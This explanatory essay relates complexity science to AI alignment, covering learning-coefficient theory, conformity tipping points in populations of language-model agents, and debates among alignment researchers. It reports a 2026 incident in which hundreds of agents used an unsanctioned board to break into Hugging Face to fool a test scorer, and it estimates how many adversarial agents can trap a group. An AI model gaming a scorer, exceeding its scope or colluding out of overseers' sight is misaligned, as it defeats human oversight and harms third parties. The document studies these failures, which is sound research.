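Some alignment researchers look for abrupt changes in training through developmental interpretability, the study of how structures form inside a network as it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the field's questions, including whether abilities develop through phase transitions and which stages come before a particular mechanism. An early success concerned induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue patterns in its input. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues linked the formation of these heads to a visible change in the training loss, the model's error on its training text.

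The main mathematical tool is singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed to describe models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains λ using the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, which shrinks like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. If a model has two parameters and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε fill a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the second parameter has no effect, the loss is just w₁² and λ falls to ½. A low coefficient means that many parameters can move freely without changing what the model does, so the solution is simple in that sense.

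The theory predicts sudden changes because of a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity. With n training examples, a solution with average loss L has a free energy of roughly n × L + λ × ln n, where λ is lower for simpler solutions, and the solution with the lowest free energy is preferred. Suppose one solution's average loss is lower by 0.01 but its λ is higher by 10. The simpler solution is preferred up to about 9,100 examples, and the more accurate one is preferred after that. The switch is abrupt even though nothing special happens to either solution at that point.

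*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used the coefficient to divide the training of small transformers into stages. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) found that the coefficient usually rises during these stages, and that it levels off as some structure or behaviour finishes forming.

Developmental interpretability shares a good deal with complexity science, though it is better described as a related field than as an offshoot. Both rely on coarse-graining and expect abrupt changes between states. "Phase transition" and "free energy" come from physics, and so do the "susceptibilities" that *Patterning* (2026) uses to connect training data to structures inside a network. In a magnet, susceptibility measures how strongly the material responds to an outside field. But the core of the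 theory is Watanabe's Bayesian statistics, and its practice of examining individual circuits comes from mechanistic interpretability. Researchers also draw on biology and child psychology for the idea of development in stages.

The Bayesian basis is also a weakness. The free-energy formula describes ideal statistical inference, but developers train models by making many small adjustments, and a network could remain in one solution long after another has become preferable. It is also unclear how much the coefficient adds to simpler measures. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that, near a trained network, any estimate of the coefficient depends on the curvature of the loss plus corrections. These corrections can matter in principle. For example, a loss of w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, as if the parameter had no effect, but its coefficient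 is ¼ instead of zero. Researchers would have to compute both measures to find out whether such differences matter in real networks.

Large models pose a further obstacle because nobody has an independent list of the mechanisms inside a pretrained language model. If the coefficient rose during training, researchers could not easily check whether a mechanism had formed at that moment. Even a reliable signal would be less useful than the neutron counts Fermi relied on, because he knew what a growing count meant. A rise in the coefficient might mean that a model had learned to match brackets or to deceive its testers, and its developers would have to look inside it to find out which.

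## Tipping points in populations of AI agents

A developer who knew exactly how a model behaves on its own could still misjudge how a group of its copies would behave. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues showed AI agents a list of one another's opinions and found that a group can settle on an opinion its members would otherwise tend to reject, and stay there. Three of the five authors belong to the Complexity Science Hub, and the team explains the result using the physics of magnets.

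### Fifty agents and a list of opinions

In the main experiment, 50 agents ran on the same language model, and each held one of two opinions. At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it what the other 49 supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, even of their own earlier answers. The prompt gave no arguments for either side and offered no reward for agreeing. De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as gun control versus gun rights, but six were matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs.

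The order parameter is the opinion balance, m, which is the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting opinion B, divided by the total. It is 1 when everyone supports A, −1 when everyone supports B, and 0 when the group is evenly divided.

One of the models was Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B. Its groups clearly preferred "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification", and always moved towards it from an even split. But when 90% of the agents started out favouring biological sex classification, almost every group stayed there. When 70% to 80% did, some groups switched and others did not. On "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", every Gemma group ended up supporting renewables, whatever its starting split. Groups running a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not get stuck in their starting position on the gender question either.

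### How a group becomes trapped

For almost every model and pair of opinions, one formula fitted the probability that an agent would choose A:

P(m) = (tanh[b(m + h)] + 1)/2

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, b measures conformity, or how strongly an agent responds to the balance of opinion, and h measures the agent's bias towards A. If b is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent chooses A 69% of the time when the others are evenly divided, but only 4% of the time when all of them support B.

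To find where such a group ends up, count each answer of A as 1 and each answer of B as −1. The average answer is then 2P − 1, which equals tanh[b(m + h)]. If the average answer is above the current balance, the balance rises, and if it is below, the balance falls. The group can therefore settle only where

m = tanh[b(m + h)]

Physicists use this equation to model a magnet in which every atom responds to the average direction of all the others. Conformity corresponds to low temperature, which makes the atoms line up, and bias corresponds to an outside magnetic field.

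With b = 2 and h = 0.2, the equation has three solutions. At m = 0.98, about 99% of the agents support A, in line with their bias. At m = −0.87, about 94% support B, although each of them leans towards A. The third solution, m = −0.43, is the dividing line. If more than about 72% of the agents support B, the group drifts into the trap of a B majority; otherwise it drifts to A.

A stronger bias brings the trapped state and the dividing line closer together until they merge and the trap disappears. At that point, the curve tanh[b(m + h)] just touches the straight line m, so both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve there is b(1 − m²), which gives m = −√(1 − 1/b). Putting this back into the equation gives the largest bias that a trapped group can have:

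h = √(1 − 1/b) − (1/b) × artanh √(1 − 1/b)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For b = 2, this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. An agent with that bias would choose its preferred opinion 74% of the time in an evenly divided group. At b = 3, the limit rises to 0.43, and even agents that would choose their preferred opinion 93% of the time can get stuck on the other one. If b is 1 or less, no group can.

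The trapped state is metastable. In a finite population, a run of chance answers will eventually free the group, but the expected wait grows roughly exponentially with the number of agents.

### Results across nine models

De Marzo and colleagues measured b and h for each model and pair of opinions. For Gemma 3 27B, over 60% of the pairs fell in the region where a group can be trapped. The share was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 30% for GPT-5 mini. Both are lightweight models from 2025, and they were tested with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. The results may not hold for larger models that reason before they answer.

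They then checked the theory on 20 random pairs per model, starting each group with 95% of its agents on the opinion they were biased against. The formula correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed trapped from those where they recovered. This is a stronger test than Johnson and Huo's because it covers 180 combinations and the results could easily have contradicted the theory.

The S-shaped curve also persisted across changes in the randomness of the model's answers, the wording of the prompt, and the size of the group, from 20 agents to 500. Changes in wording shifted b and h enough to move some pairs into or out of the trapping region, so the percentages are approximate. In larger groups, bias tended to weaken while conformity held steady or rose slightly, which would make traps more common.

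De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable, but their evidence for this is weaker. They compared a larger and a smaller model in each of three families. The larger model tended to conform more, but the difference was pronounced in only one family.

### How many adversaries it takes

Someone could deliberately push a group into a trap. De Marzo and colleagues took groups that had settled on A, added stubborn agents that always supported B, and later removed them. On the gender question, the groups stayed with B after the removal. This is hysteresis, and it occurred even though no agent remembered anything. The effect persisted only through the list of current opinions, which each agent read and then helped to reproduce.

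According to the paper's abstract, "small numbers of adversarial agents" can cause such irreversible shifts. In the illustrated case, however, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones, making up 41% of the combined group. When the topic was renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents against 50 ordinary ones produced no lasting change.

The attack may have needed fewer than 35 stubborn agents. De Marzo and colleagues report that in some cases stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the ordinary ones were enough, which means four or fewer for a group of 50. Their theory allows this, but only under narrow conditions. With b = 2 and a bias of 0.2, their equation gives a threshold of about 20 stubborn agents for every 50 ordinary ones. With no bias, the threshold is still about ten. The threshold for pushing a group away from its preferred opinion falls below five only if conformity is at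 most about 1.5 and the bias is close to zero, which means the group had hardly any preference to begin with. Chance can tip a real group somewhat earlier than the equation predicts, but "small numbers" describes only the easiest cases.

Tipping a group in the other direction takes far fewer agents. With b = 2 and a bias of 0.2, two or three stubborn agents in favour of A would be enough to free 50 agents trapped on B. An operator who knew that a group was trapped could therefore release it by adding a few such agents. The attacker's best response is to appear more numerous. An agent responds to the opinions it sees, so a few accounts that post constantly could have the effect of many. An attacker could even show a single agent an invented list of peers.

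### From political opinions to dangerous conduct

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it settles on the opposite of the view it would choose if it started evenly split, so a group that leans towards dogs but ends up supporting cats is misaligned. On most of the political questions, people disagree about which answer is right, and many developers would prefer their models not to lean either way. If a network of agents all adopted one side, it could do harm by distorting public debate, but the experiments do not show agents abandoning a safety rule.

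Developers train models much more firmly against helping with an attack than against supporting, say, voluntary military service. In the theory, firm preferences protect a group, as they did on renewable energy. If a model would refuse a harmful request 99% of the time when its peers were evenly divided, a group of these agents would always return to refusing at a conformity (b) between 2 and 4, but could get stuck complying at b = 5. Whether conformity threatens safety therefore depends on its strength relative to the model's aversion to the act, and De Marzo and colleagues did not measure either for dangerous requests.

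An agent also gives up nothing by choosing one phrase over another. A real attack takes many steps, and at each one the agent could stop or its peers could pressure it again. Researchers could test whether these differences matter by having agents choose between two actions instead of two opinions, such as carrying out a prohibited instruction or reporting it to the operator.

### Conventions and committed minorities

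Groups can also develop preferences that their members did not have at the start. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired agents at random and asked each to name a letter (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a group. Groups of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from still converged on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged.

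When only Q and M were available, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B showed no significant preference in their first choice, so an evaluator who tested only that choice would have called the model unbiased. By their third choice, 56% picked M because of how they responded to failure. An agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore became more common, which gave other agents more reason to choose it.

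Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the other letter. In a similar experiment with people, the committed group had to reach about 25% to change everyone's convention. With language models, the critical share ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2 70B (16 in a group of 24, a majority). These extremes are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used a shorter memory and a different time limit for Llama 3 70B. Groups running on Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

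De Marzo and colleagues found that agents conformed without any reward for it, whereas Flint Ashery and colleagues rewarded their agents for matching one another. Both experiments suggest that the share of agents needed to tip a group depends heavily on what the group already favours, so a rule of thumb such as 25% would be a poor guide to how many hostile agents a system can tolerate.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the letter game shows anything spontaneous. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, they argue that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training text and reproduced its usual result. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that such contamination can spoil some experiments, but maintain that theirs showed real collective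 dynamics that differed between models. Recognising the game could explain why groups converge, but it explains less well why an agent treats Q and M differently after the same kind of failure. For safety, the origin of the behaviour matters less than the behaviour itself, because an agent that learned from human writing to follow the crowd would still follow it.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

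In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but many found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI then invited two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, where the agents posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

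The agents were working on tests that many could not pass by the permitted method. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how it worked. At first, about 20% of the agents on the board took part. After one agent showed that it could access data, the share quickly rose above 90%. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and one gave its peers as a reason to carry on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that refused to take part at all, and none that tried to alert a human.

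Peer influence sometimes restrained agents instead. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

The agents also appeared willing to put the group first. Some risked failing their own test so that others could learn from the result. One wrote "We should obey collective", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), which also reports that a METR researcher not involved in the investigation called the agents a "complex mini-society".

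### Peer influence or identical copies

The jump from 20% to over 90% looks like a tipping point, but the agents may have acted alike without conforming to one another. About 95% of those involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest ran on OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model that face the same problem and read the same news will tend to do the same thing, even if none of them responds to what the others do. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, over 90% joined. If each had decided independently and had a 90% chance of joining, about 480 would have joined, so high participation alone is not evidence of conformity.

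The agents' tasks explain much of what happened. According to Xakep's *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's report, the 898 tasks in the test included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 tasks accounted for 93% of the discussion on the board, about 47 times as much per task as the rest. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress says that researchers essentially triggered the incident by setting about 200 impossible tasks.

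The reasons agents gave for joining also point mainly to a shared goal. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. By this classification, 97 wanted information about the scorer, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced it.

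The board's history also fits the view that copies act alike. Xakep reports that agents had built an earlier version, which OpenAI's engineers wiped out in early July when they rebuilt the system underneath it. Agents set up a new one within about a day of the tests resuming. In the model of De Marzo and colleagues, a group's only memory is its current state, so a fresh start should erase the effect of past influence. The agents still built a board again, which suggests that the tendency came from the model or the task. This evidence concerns only the building of the board, not the decision to attack.

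Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Anderson thinks peers may have made a problem worse in agents already prone to it. Misbehaviour can spread from agent to agent, or a shared environment can set it off in many agents at once. Monitors could go wrong along with the agents they watch, so Anderson recommends running them on different models, ideally from a different family.

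There is some direct evidence that agents influenced one another. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but no other agent ever used it. Hours later, a second agent set up a mailbox, apparently without copying the first, and received messages there. A later agent did copy the idea. It inspected another mailbox, described mailboxes as a "new convention" and made its own. Agents also accepted hundreds of assignments from a single coordinator. OpenAI thinks that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more ready to defer to one another. De Marzo and colleagues' formula does not cover following an assignment, which is different from following a majority.

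Conformity is easier to establish in their experiments than in the attack on Hugging Face. In the experiments, copies of one model, asked the same question, ended up on opposite sides depending on where the group began, which a shared disposition cannot explain. The attack happened only once, so nobody can compare it with a run in which fewer peers had joined. The best substitute would be to take records of agents just before they joined, change only the number of peers who appeared to be taking part, and see whether the model still joined. This may no longer be possible for the main model, since OpenAI told the investigators that even its own researchers could not run it.

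On the available evidence, shared training and impossible tasks probably explain why so many agents were inclined to cheat, and the board explains how they were able to cheat together. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. Seeing peers cheat seems to have made agents somewhat less hesitant, but nobody has measured how much.

The incident was a serious crime by machines against one company, but it fell well short of a catastrophe. Most of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running on 12 July, probably because of some outside process. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones. Her concern is reasonable as far as coordination goes, because hundreds of agents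 worked together for days on something they had described as out of bounds. But their aim was to pass a test, and they showed little interest in avoiding detection by people. A takeover would require agents to pursue a much larger goal and persist while people tried to stop them.

### Whether aligning each system is enough

Gerrit Großmann, a computer scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, uses both the opinion experiments and the Hugging Face attack in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). He argues more broadly that aligning individual AI systems would not make society safe, even if developers could do it. He claims that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned. In his view, aligning the group would not be enough either, because the group interacts with people, firms and governments, and developers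 would have to establish alignment again at each level.

Großmann supports this with several experiments besides the one by De Marzo and colleagues. In one, organisations of AI agents met business goals better than a single agent but scored worse on ethical criteria, although the underlying models had been through the same ethical training. In another, changing only the order in which agents spoke altered the group's decisions. He concedes that these studies define alignment in different ways and that none shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The experiments therefore show that today's safety training does not carry over reliably to groups, but not that perfect alignment would fail to carry over.

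An alignment researcher could reply that an agent was never aligned if it drops its principles because 49 others have done so. Developers want models that refuse to help with an attack whoever else is helping, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not meet that standard individually. The opinion experiments support this reply, although De Marzo and colleagues conclude that testing individual agents gives no guarantee about the group. They predicted how groups would behave from b and h, which both describe how one agent answers when it sees a list of opinions. A single agent also shows the bias towards M in the letter game if the tester gives it the right history. A developer could therefore test for failures of this kind one model at a time, as long as the tests included peer pressure.

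This would be hard to do thoroughly, because real agents exchange arguments, files and orders as well as opinions, and nobody could test every history. Still, it turns an objection to alignment into a further requirement for it. Großmann calls the pursuit of alignment "misguided" in his abstract, but concludes more mildly that alignment research has value. The milder claim is easier to defend, since a safeguard can be necessary without being sufficient.

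The reply is less effective when no agent does anything it should refuse. Großmann's examples include public bodies that receive more applications and comments than their staff can read, because AI has made each one take almost no effort to write. Every request is legitimate, so a model that resisted all peer pressure would still help with it. He also cites predictive policing, in which software sends more officers to an area, they record more crime there, and the software then sends even more. Testing an agent under peer pressure would not reveal either problem, because the harm comes from the total effect on an institution.

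Neither example is close to a catastrophe. Großmann anticipates the objection that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect of AI. He answers that nobody can reliably identify catastrophic risks in advance, because small changes in a complex society can combine and cross thresholds. That is a good reason to monitor AI systems after release and make institutions more resilient, but not knowing which small harms might combine does not make it likely that any will. To show that aligned systems could together cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control, he would need to describe a sequence of events in which each system acts acceptably and people still fail to notice or correct the result in time.

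## The argument among alignment researchers over complexity science

Some alignment researchers have for years shared Großmann's complaint that their field neglects the wider system. In 2022 the machine-learning researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside urged their colleagues to learn from the study of complex systems. Jacob Steinhardt, whose group Hendrycks had been in as a doctoral student, made a similar case in 2023. Other alignment researchers doubt that complex systems science has much to teach them, and ask what it has got right.

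### The case for adoption

Hendrycks and Woodside begin by arguing that two ways of simplifying a system fail when its parts interact strongly. Studying the parts separately misses the effects of their interactions, and so does much of statistics, because it assumes that the parts are independent.

They apply this first to accidents. Investigators used to trace an accident back through a chain of events to a root cause. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has advised many industries on dangerous technologies, instead looks for contributing factors, such as pressure to deliver quickly, small safety budgets, retaliation against whistleblowers, and false alarms that lead staff to ignore warnings. She considers safety culture, an organisation's general attitude to safety, the most important factor to fix. In the attack on Hugging Face, leaky isolation, about 200 impossible tasks and training that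 may have encouraged agents to defer to one another all seem to have contributed, and it would be hard to single out one as the root cause.

AI safety researchers often ask how a project would directly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Hendrycks and Woodside think this undervalues indirect contributions. Richer countries have lower child mortality, even though nobody can say that a particular child survived because her country grew richer. Similarly, a better safety culture could prevent a catastrophe without anyone being able to trace how. Statisticians can compare wealth and mortality across many countries, but nobody will ever have data on many existential catastrophes. Hendrycks and Woodside accept this and recommend factors that have helped in other dangerous industries, which is sensible to the extent that AI resembles those industries.

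They also argue that deep learning systems are complex systems, because these systems spread each function over many parts and organise themselves during training. They draw their lessons mostly from *The Systems Bible*, a wry book of maxims that the paediatrician John Gall first published in 1975. One maxim is that the goals of a system's parts come before those of the whole. Hendrycks and Woodside connect it to mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model itself pursues a goal that differs from the one its training rewarded. Their weakest claim is their conclusion that complex systems theory can predict problems as well as explain them. Gall's maxim does not specify which systems will go wrong, how, or when, so nobody could have used it to forecast mesa-optimisation, and the absence of mesa-optimisation would not have refuted it.

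### Reductionism and the spread of research

One reader objected that reductionism works well on systems with feedback. Epidemiologists start with rules for how one person infects another, then calculate the course of an epidemic step by step. The best quantitative work on cascades and AI agents supports this objection. Buldyrev and colleagues derived the collapse of two networks from a rule about single nodes, and De Marzo and colleagues predicted the behaviour of groups from two numbers measured in individual agents. Statistical methods also work better on such systems than Hendrycks and Woodside suggest, since statistical physics is largely a theory of parts that depend on one another. Their warning applies only to studying parts in isolation and then adding up the results.

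Hendrycks and Woodside want the community to spread its effort over many lines of research. They expect the factors that determine success to multiply, so a technical solution achieves nothing if no developer adopts it. If a solution has a 60% chance of working and a 50% chance of being adopted, its chance of success is 30%. If researchers raised the chance of it working to 90% but let the chance of adoption fall to 10%, its chance of success would drop to 9%.

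Another reader disputed their comparison with investment, arguing that investors diversify because they will give up some return to reduce variance, whereas people trying to prevent extinction should maximise the chance of preventing it. Whether diversifying helps depends on how much each extra researcher adds. For example, there might be two independent approaches, either of which would be enough. The first has a 10% chance of success if every researcher works on it, and the second has a 6% chance if they all work on that instead. If half the researchers produce half the chance, splitting them evenly gives a total of 7.9%, which is worse than putting everyone on the first approach. If half the researchers produce 80% of the chance, splitting them gives 12.4%. The reader still leaned towards diversity, partly for what the community would learn from it. Complexity science does not settle the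 question because it does not show which of these cases AI safety resembles.

### Steinhardt on systems that resist control

Steinhardt's 2023 essay is more about the models themselves. He argues that the usual engineering principles, such as reliability, redundancy and modularity, are not enough for complex adaptive systems, because such systems respond to attempts to control them. For example, building roads to relieve congestion attracts more drivers, and a predator brought into a park to control an invasive species may also wipe out native ones.

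Steinhardt's most interesting example comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. At times the reproduction number R, the average number of people each patient infected, stayed close to 1 because people became careless when cases fell and careful when they rose. He says this made many policies surprisingly ineffective. A simple model suggests that such policies could still have reduced infections. Let R = R₀/(1 + I), where I is the current level of infection and R₀ is what R would be if nobody took care. Infection settles where R equals 1, so I = R₀ − 1. If masks cut R₀ from 3 to 2, R soon returns to 1, but the level of infection falls from 2 to 1. The policy looks useless to an official who watches only R, although it has halved the number of patients. Feedback can therefore stop a policy from having a lasting effect on one quantity without stopping it from changing another.

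Steinhardt is most concerned about emergent goals. An ant colony finds food and defends its nest although each ant follows simple rules, and organisations tend to preserve themselves and grow regardless of what their founders intended. A neural network that acquired such goals might resist correction and seek power, which could lead to a permanent loss of human control. Steinhardt anticipates the objection that neurons, unlike ants or firms, are not adaptive agents. He replies that groups of neurons might form units with their own goals, much like the compulsions in obsessive-compulsive disorder, which seem to protect themselves by producing reasons to obey them. This reply establishes only that such goals are possible. He also notes that users and other AI systems form a larger adaptive system around any model. Steinhardt conceded that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet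 common in deep networks.

Steinhardt's safety measures are more specific than the argument for them. One is to use good overseers from the start of training. The idea comes from medicine, where a weak dose of antibiotics lets partly resistant bacteria survive and evolve. Steinhardt thinks that training a model with poor overseers first and better ones later could similarly teach it to deceive in stages. Suppose a deception earns one point if it works and loses one point if the overseers catch it. If they catch 30% of deceptions, deceiving earns 0.4 points on average, so training encourages it. If they catch 90% from the start, deceiving loses 0.8 points on average, and the model may never learn to do it.

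He also recommends training models to accept being shut down, giving them limited aims, and not building some systems at all. He favours a variety of models because different models can check one another. Anderson's advice to run monitors on a different family of models follows the same reasoning. But Steinhardt warns that models with different goals might compete in ways that make the population of AI systems more dangerous.

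A critic in the comments called Steinhardt's main thesis circular, since people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand. This is unfair, because Steinhardt defines complex adaptive systems by their interacting and adapting parts. The critic's objection to the examples was stronger. Most of them describe a single failed attempt at control, but people who can observe the result usually try again. Steinhardt also did not count successes, such as the eradication of smallpox. The critic also pointed out that deliberate killing has caused far more deaths than accidents, so a focus on systems that nobody can control might neglect the larger danger. Steinhardt's emergent goals fall between the two categories, because an AI system could do deliberate harm that no person intended.

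### Lessons for systems more capable than people

Engineers learned system safety from accidents that left people alive to investigate them. A reader of Hendrycks and Woodside asked what use such lessons would be if the first serious failure of a superhuman AI killed everyone. The same reader doubted that methods for systems built by and for people would work for something more intelligent than its builders. A reader of Steinhardt's essay similarly argued that high-quality oversight will not exist once a model is far more capable than its overseers.

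Hendrycks and Woodside partly answer this in their essay by proposing to make today's simpler systems safe and then scale them up carefully. Hendrycks developed this view in a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024), whose chapter on complex systems treats both AI systems and the societies that use them as complex systems. One section, *Introduction to Complex Systems*, has students match examples to the hallmarks of complexity. An economic bubble, for instance, shows feedback, because rising prices attract buyers who push prices higher. It also shows self-organised criticality, like a sandpile that grows until it avalanches.

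Another part, *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, says that making AI safe will probably require trial and error. It warns that new properties can "switch on" as a system grows, so a safe small system does not guarantee a safe large one. But it adds that scaling up a working system is still more likely to succeed than building a large one from scratch. The chapter's *Conclusion* describes AI safety as a "wicked problem" that needs continuing effort, unlike a mathematical puzzle, which can be solved once.

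This is good advice for failures that people survive, but it does not answer the objection about a failure that nobody survives. Trial and error works only when people can correct their errors, and a dangerous property that appeared at the last step of scaling would leave nobody to do so. Careful scaling helps only if small steps produce less serious failures first.

The objection about intelligence is less decisive, because controllers need not be cleverer than what they control. Bank regulators, for example, can limit risks that bankers understand better than they do. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report in Leveson's tradition, quotes her definition of system safety as "the management of hazards", which starts with identifying them. A more capable system causes trouble at that first step. An operator can cap the system's access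 to money or computing power without understanding its plans, but if the system can hide a hazard from the operator, every later step fails too.

The most practical advice in Hendrycks and Woodside's essay comes from this engineering tradition. A developer could follow all of that advice without accepting any claims about emergence or critical transitions, so its value is not strong evidence for complexity science as a whole.

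### "Usually a trap"

The most direct exchange on that broader question was *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, a dialogue in which Oliver Habryka and Nora Ammann debated what the field was worth. Ammann published it on 2 December 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum at the centre of the alignment community, which Habryka runs. Ammann co-founded PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences into AI safety.

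Habryka said he had a strong prior belief that complex-systems thinking "is usually a trap". He had tried hard several times to follow the field, including papers from the Santa Fe Institute, but decided that the writers "weren't really saying anything". He thought researchers make progress together when they share a way of settling disputes, such as proof in mathematics or statistics in experimental work, and he suspected that interdisciplinary work often lacks one. He also thought that general ability matters more than a mixture of specialisms, and claimed that it is not that rare to win Nobel prizes in two fields. Only Marie Curie has won in two sciences, which makes this a poor example, though Habryka later replied to a critic that even a few cases would far exceed what chance predicts.

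Ammann conceded that some of the work is "kinda hollow", including one of the papers Habryka had in mind, and did not insist that complex systems research was a single scientific field. But she thought the better work shared methods. It applies tools from physics, network science and dynamical systems across subjects, so the same kind of scaling law might describe both organisms and cities. Habryka liked the idea of defining a field by its methods. He then asked what successes the field had had and what mechanism, which he called a "ratchet", let it keep what it had learned and make progress.

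Her other defence was that a researcher may hold the environment fixed to make a problem manageable, then forget having done so and conclude that everything important happens inside the agent. The later experiments on conformity are evidence for her argument, because an agent's answer depended on what its peers supported.

Ammann also argued that common principles may govern intelligent behaviour in brains, markets and machines. If so, researchers can learn something about future AI, which they cannot yet examine, from systems they can examine now. Habryka was sympathetic and admired Eliezer Yudkowsky's older comparison between evolution and AI training, but he could not think of any recent work of this kind that he had found very useful. Ammann partly agreed and named several promising lines of research, including how populations of language models evolve as they interact, and accounts of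 deception and power-seeking precise enough for researchers to recognise them at unfamiliar scales. She presented these as directions to pursue, not as the successes Habryka had asked for.

### A test case from economics

Ammann's clearest example of progress was complexity economics. Classical models often assume rational, identical agents and a market in equilibrium. Complexity economists drop these assumptions and simulate agents that differ, learn and make mistakes. Habryka asked whether this works and looked up a case himself.

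The case was the economic complexity index, which César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann built from data on which countries export which products. Suppose one country exports shirts, engines and microscopes, a second exports shirts and engines, and a third exports only shirts. Shirts then have three exporters, engines two and microscopes one, so the first country's products average 2 exporters, the second's 2.5 and the third's 3. A country that exports many products that few others can make probably has many different skills. The index refines this idea by repeating the averaging between countries and products.

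Wikipedia reported a claim that the index predicts growth in income per person 5 to 20 times better than measures of governance, competitiveness and education. Habryka first guessed that the claim was "fake somehow" and that past growth would predict future growth better. After a quick search, he found no convincing criticism of the index and a favourable article by Our World in Data, and he accepted that the index had more substance than he had thought.

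Neither of them ran the comparison he had proposed. A ratio of 20 means little by itself, because if a rival measure explained 1% of the differences in growth, an index 20 times better would still explain only 20%. To settle the matter, an economist would forecast growth from past growth and current income, then add the index and see how much the forecasts improved for years not used to build the index. Even a clear success would show that the method can work in economics, where there are decades of data on many countries, but it would be little evidence that the method works for a kind of AI system that does not yet exist.

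Ammann admitted that the field had fewer visible successes than she would have expected, which made her somewhat less confident in it. One explanation she offered was that successful ideas join the mainstream and are no longer called complexity science. That probably happens sometimes, but a defender could use it to excuse any lack of results. In the comments on *Complex systems research as a field and its relevance to AI*, a supporter of complexity economics conceded that its simulations have so many adjustable settings that they are hard to get right, and wondered whether "it still needs more time" was a trap.

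### Theories that change what they describe

Much of the dialogue dealt with theories that can change what they describe. Ammann pointed out that a World Bank forecast can change how much people invest in a country. Habryka thought that such effects are usually too small to be worth studying, since supply and demand balance whether or not anyone knows the theory. He made an exception for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, because chip makers used it to set their targets.

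He also worried about what this interest does to scholars. Some stop reporting on society and start trying to improve it through their theories, which he thinks has badly damaged the study of history. Ammann strongly agreed about the danger but still wanted alignment researchers to take the effect seriously. The two agreed that most individual papers should ignore it.

The effect sometimes distorts the evidence for a theory's success. Suppose a house would sell for 100 without a published forecast. If an algorithm's published forecast is 120 and the buyer and seller settle on 110, the algorithm's error falls from 20 to 10, although the algorithm has not improved. Habryka argued that AI predictors are easier to study than human experts because researchers can retrain them on the same data and run them again. Doing so shows what the predictor would forecast, but not how buyers would react.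 Researchers could measure the reaction by publishing forecasts for some randomly chosen houses and withholding them for others.

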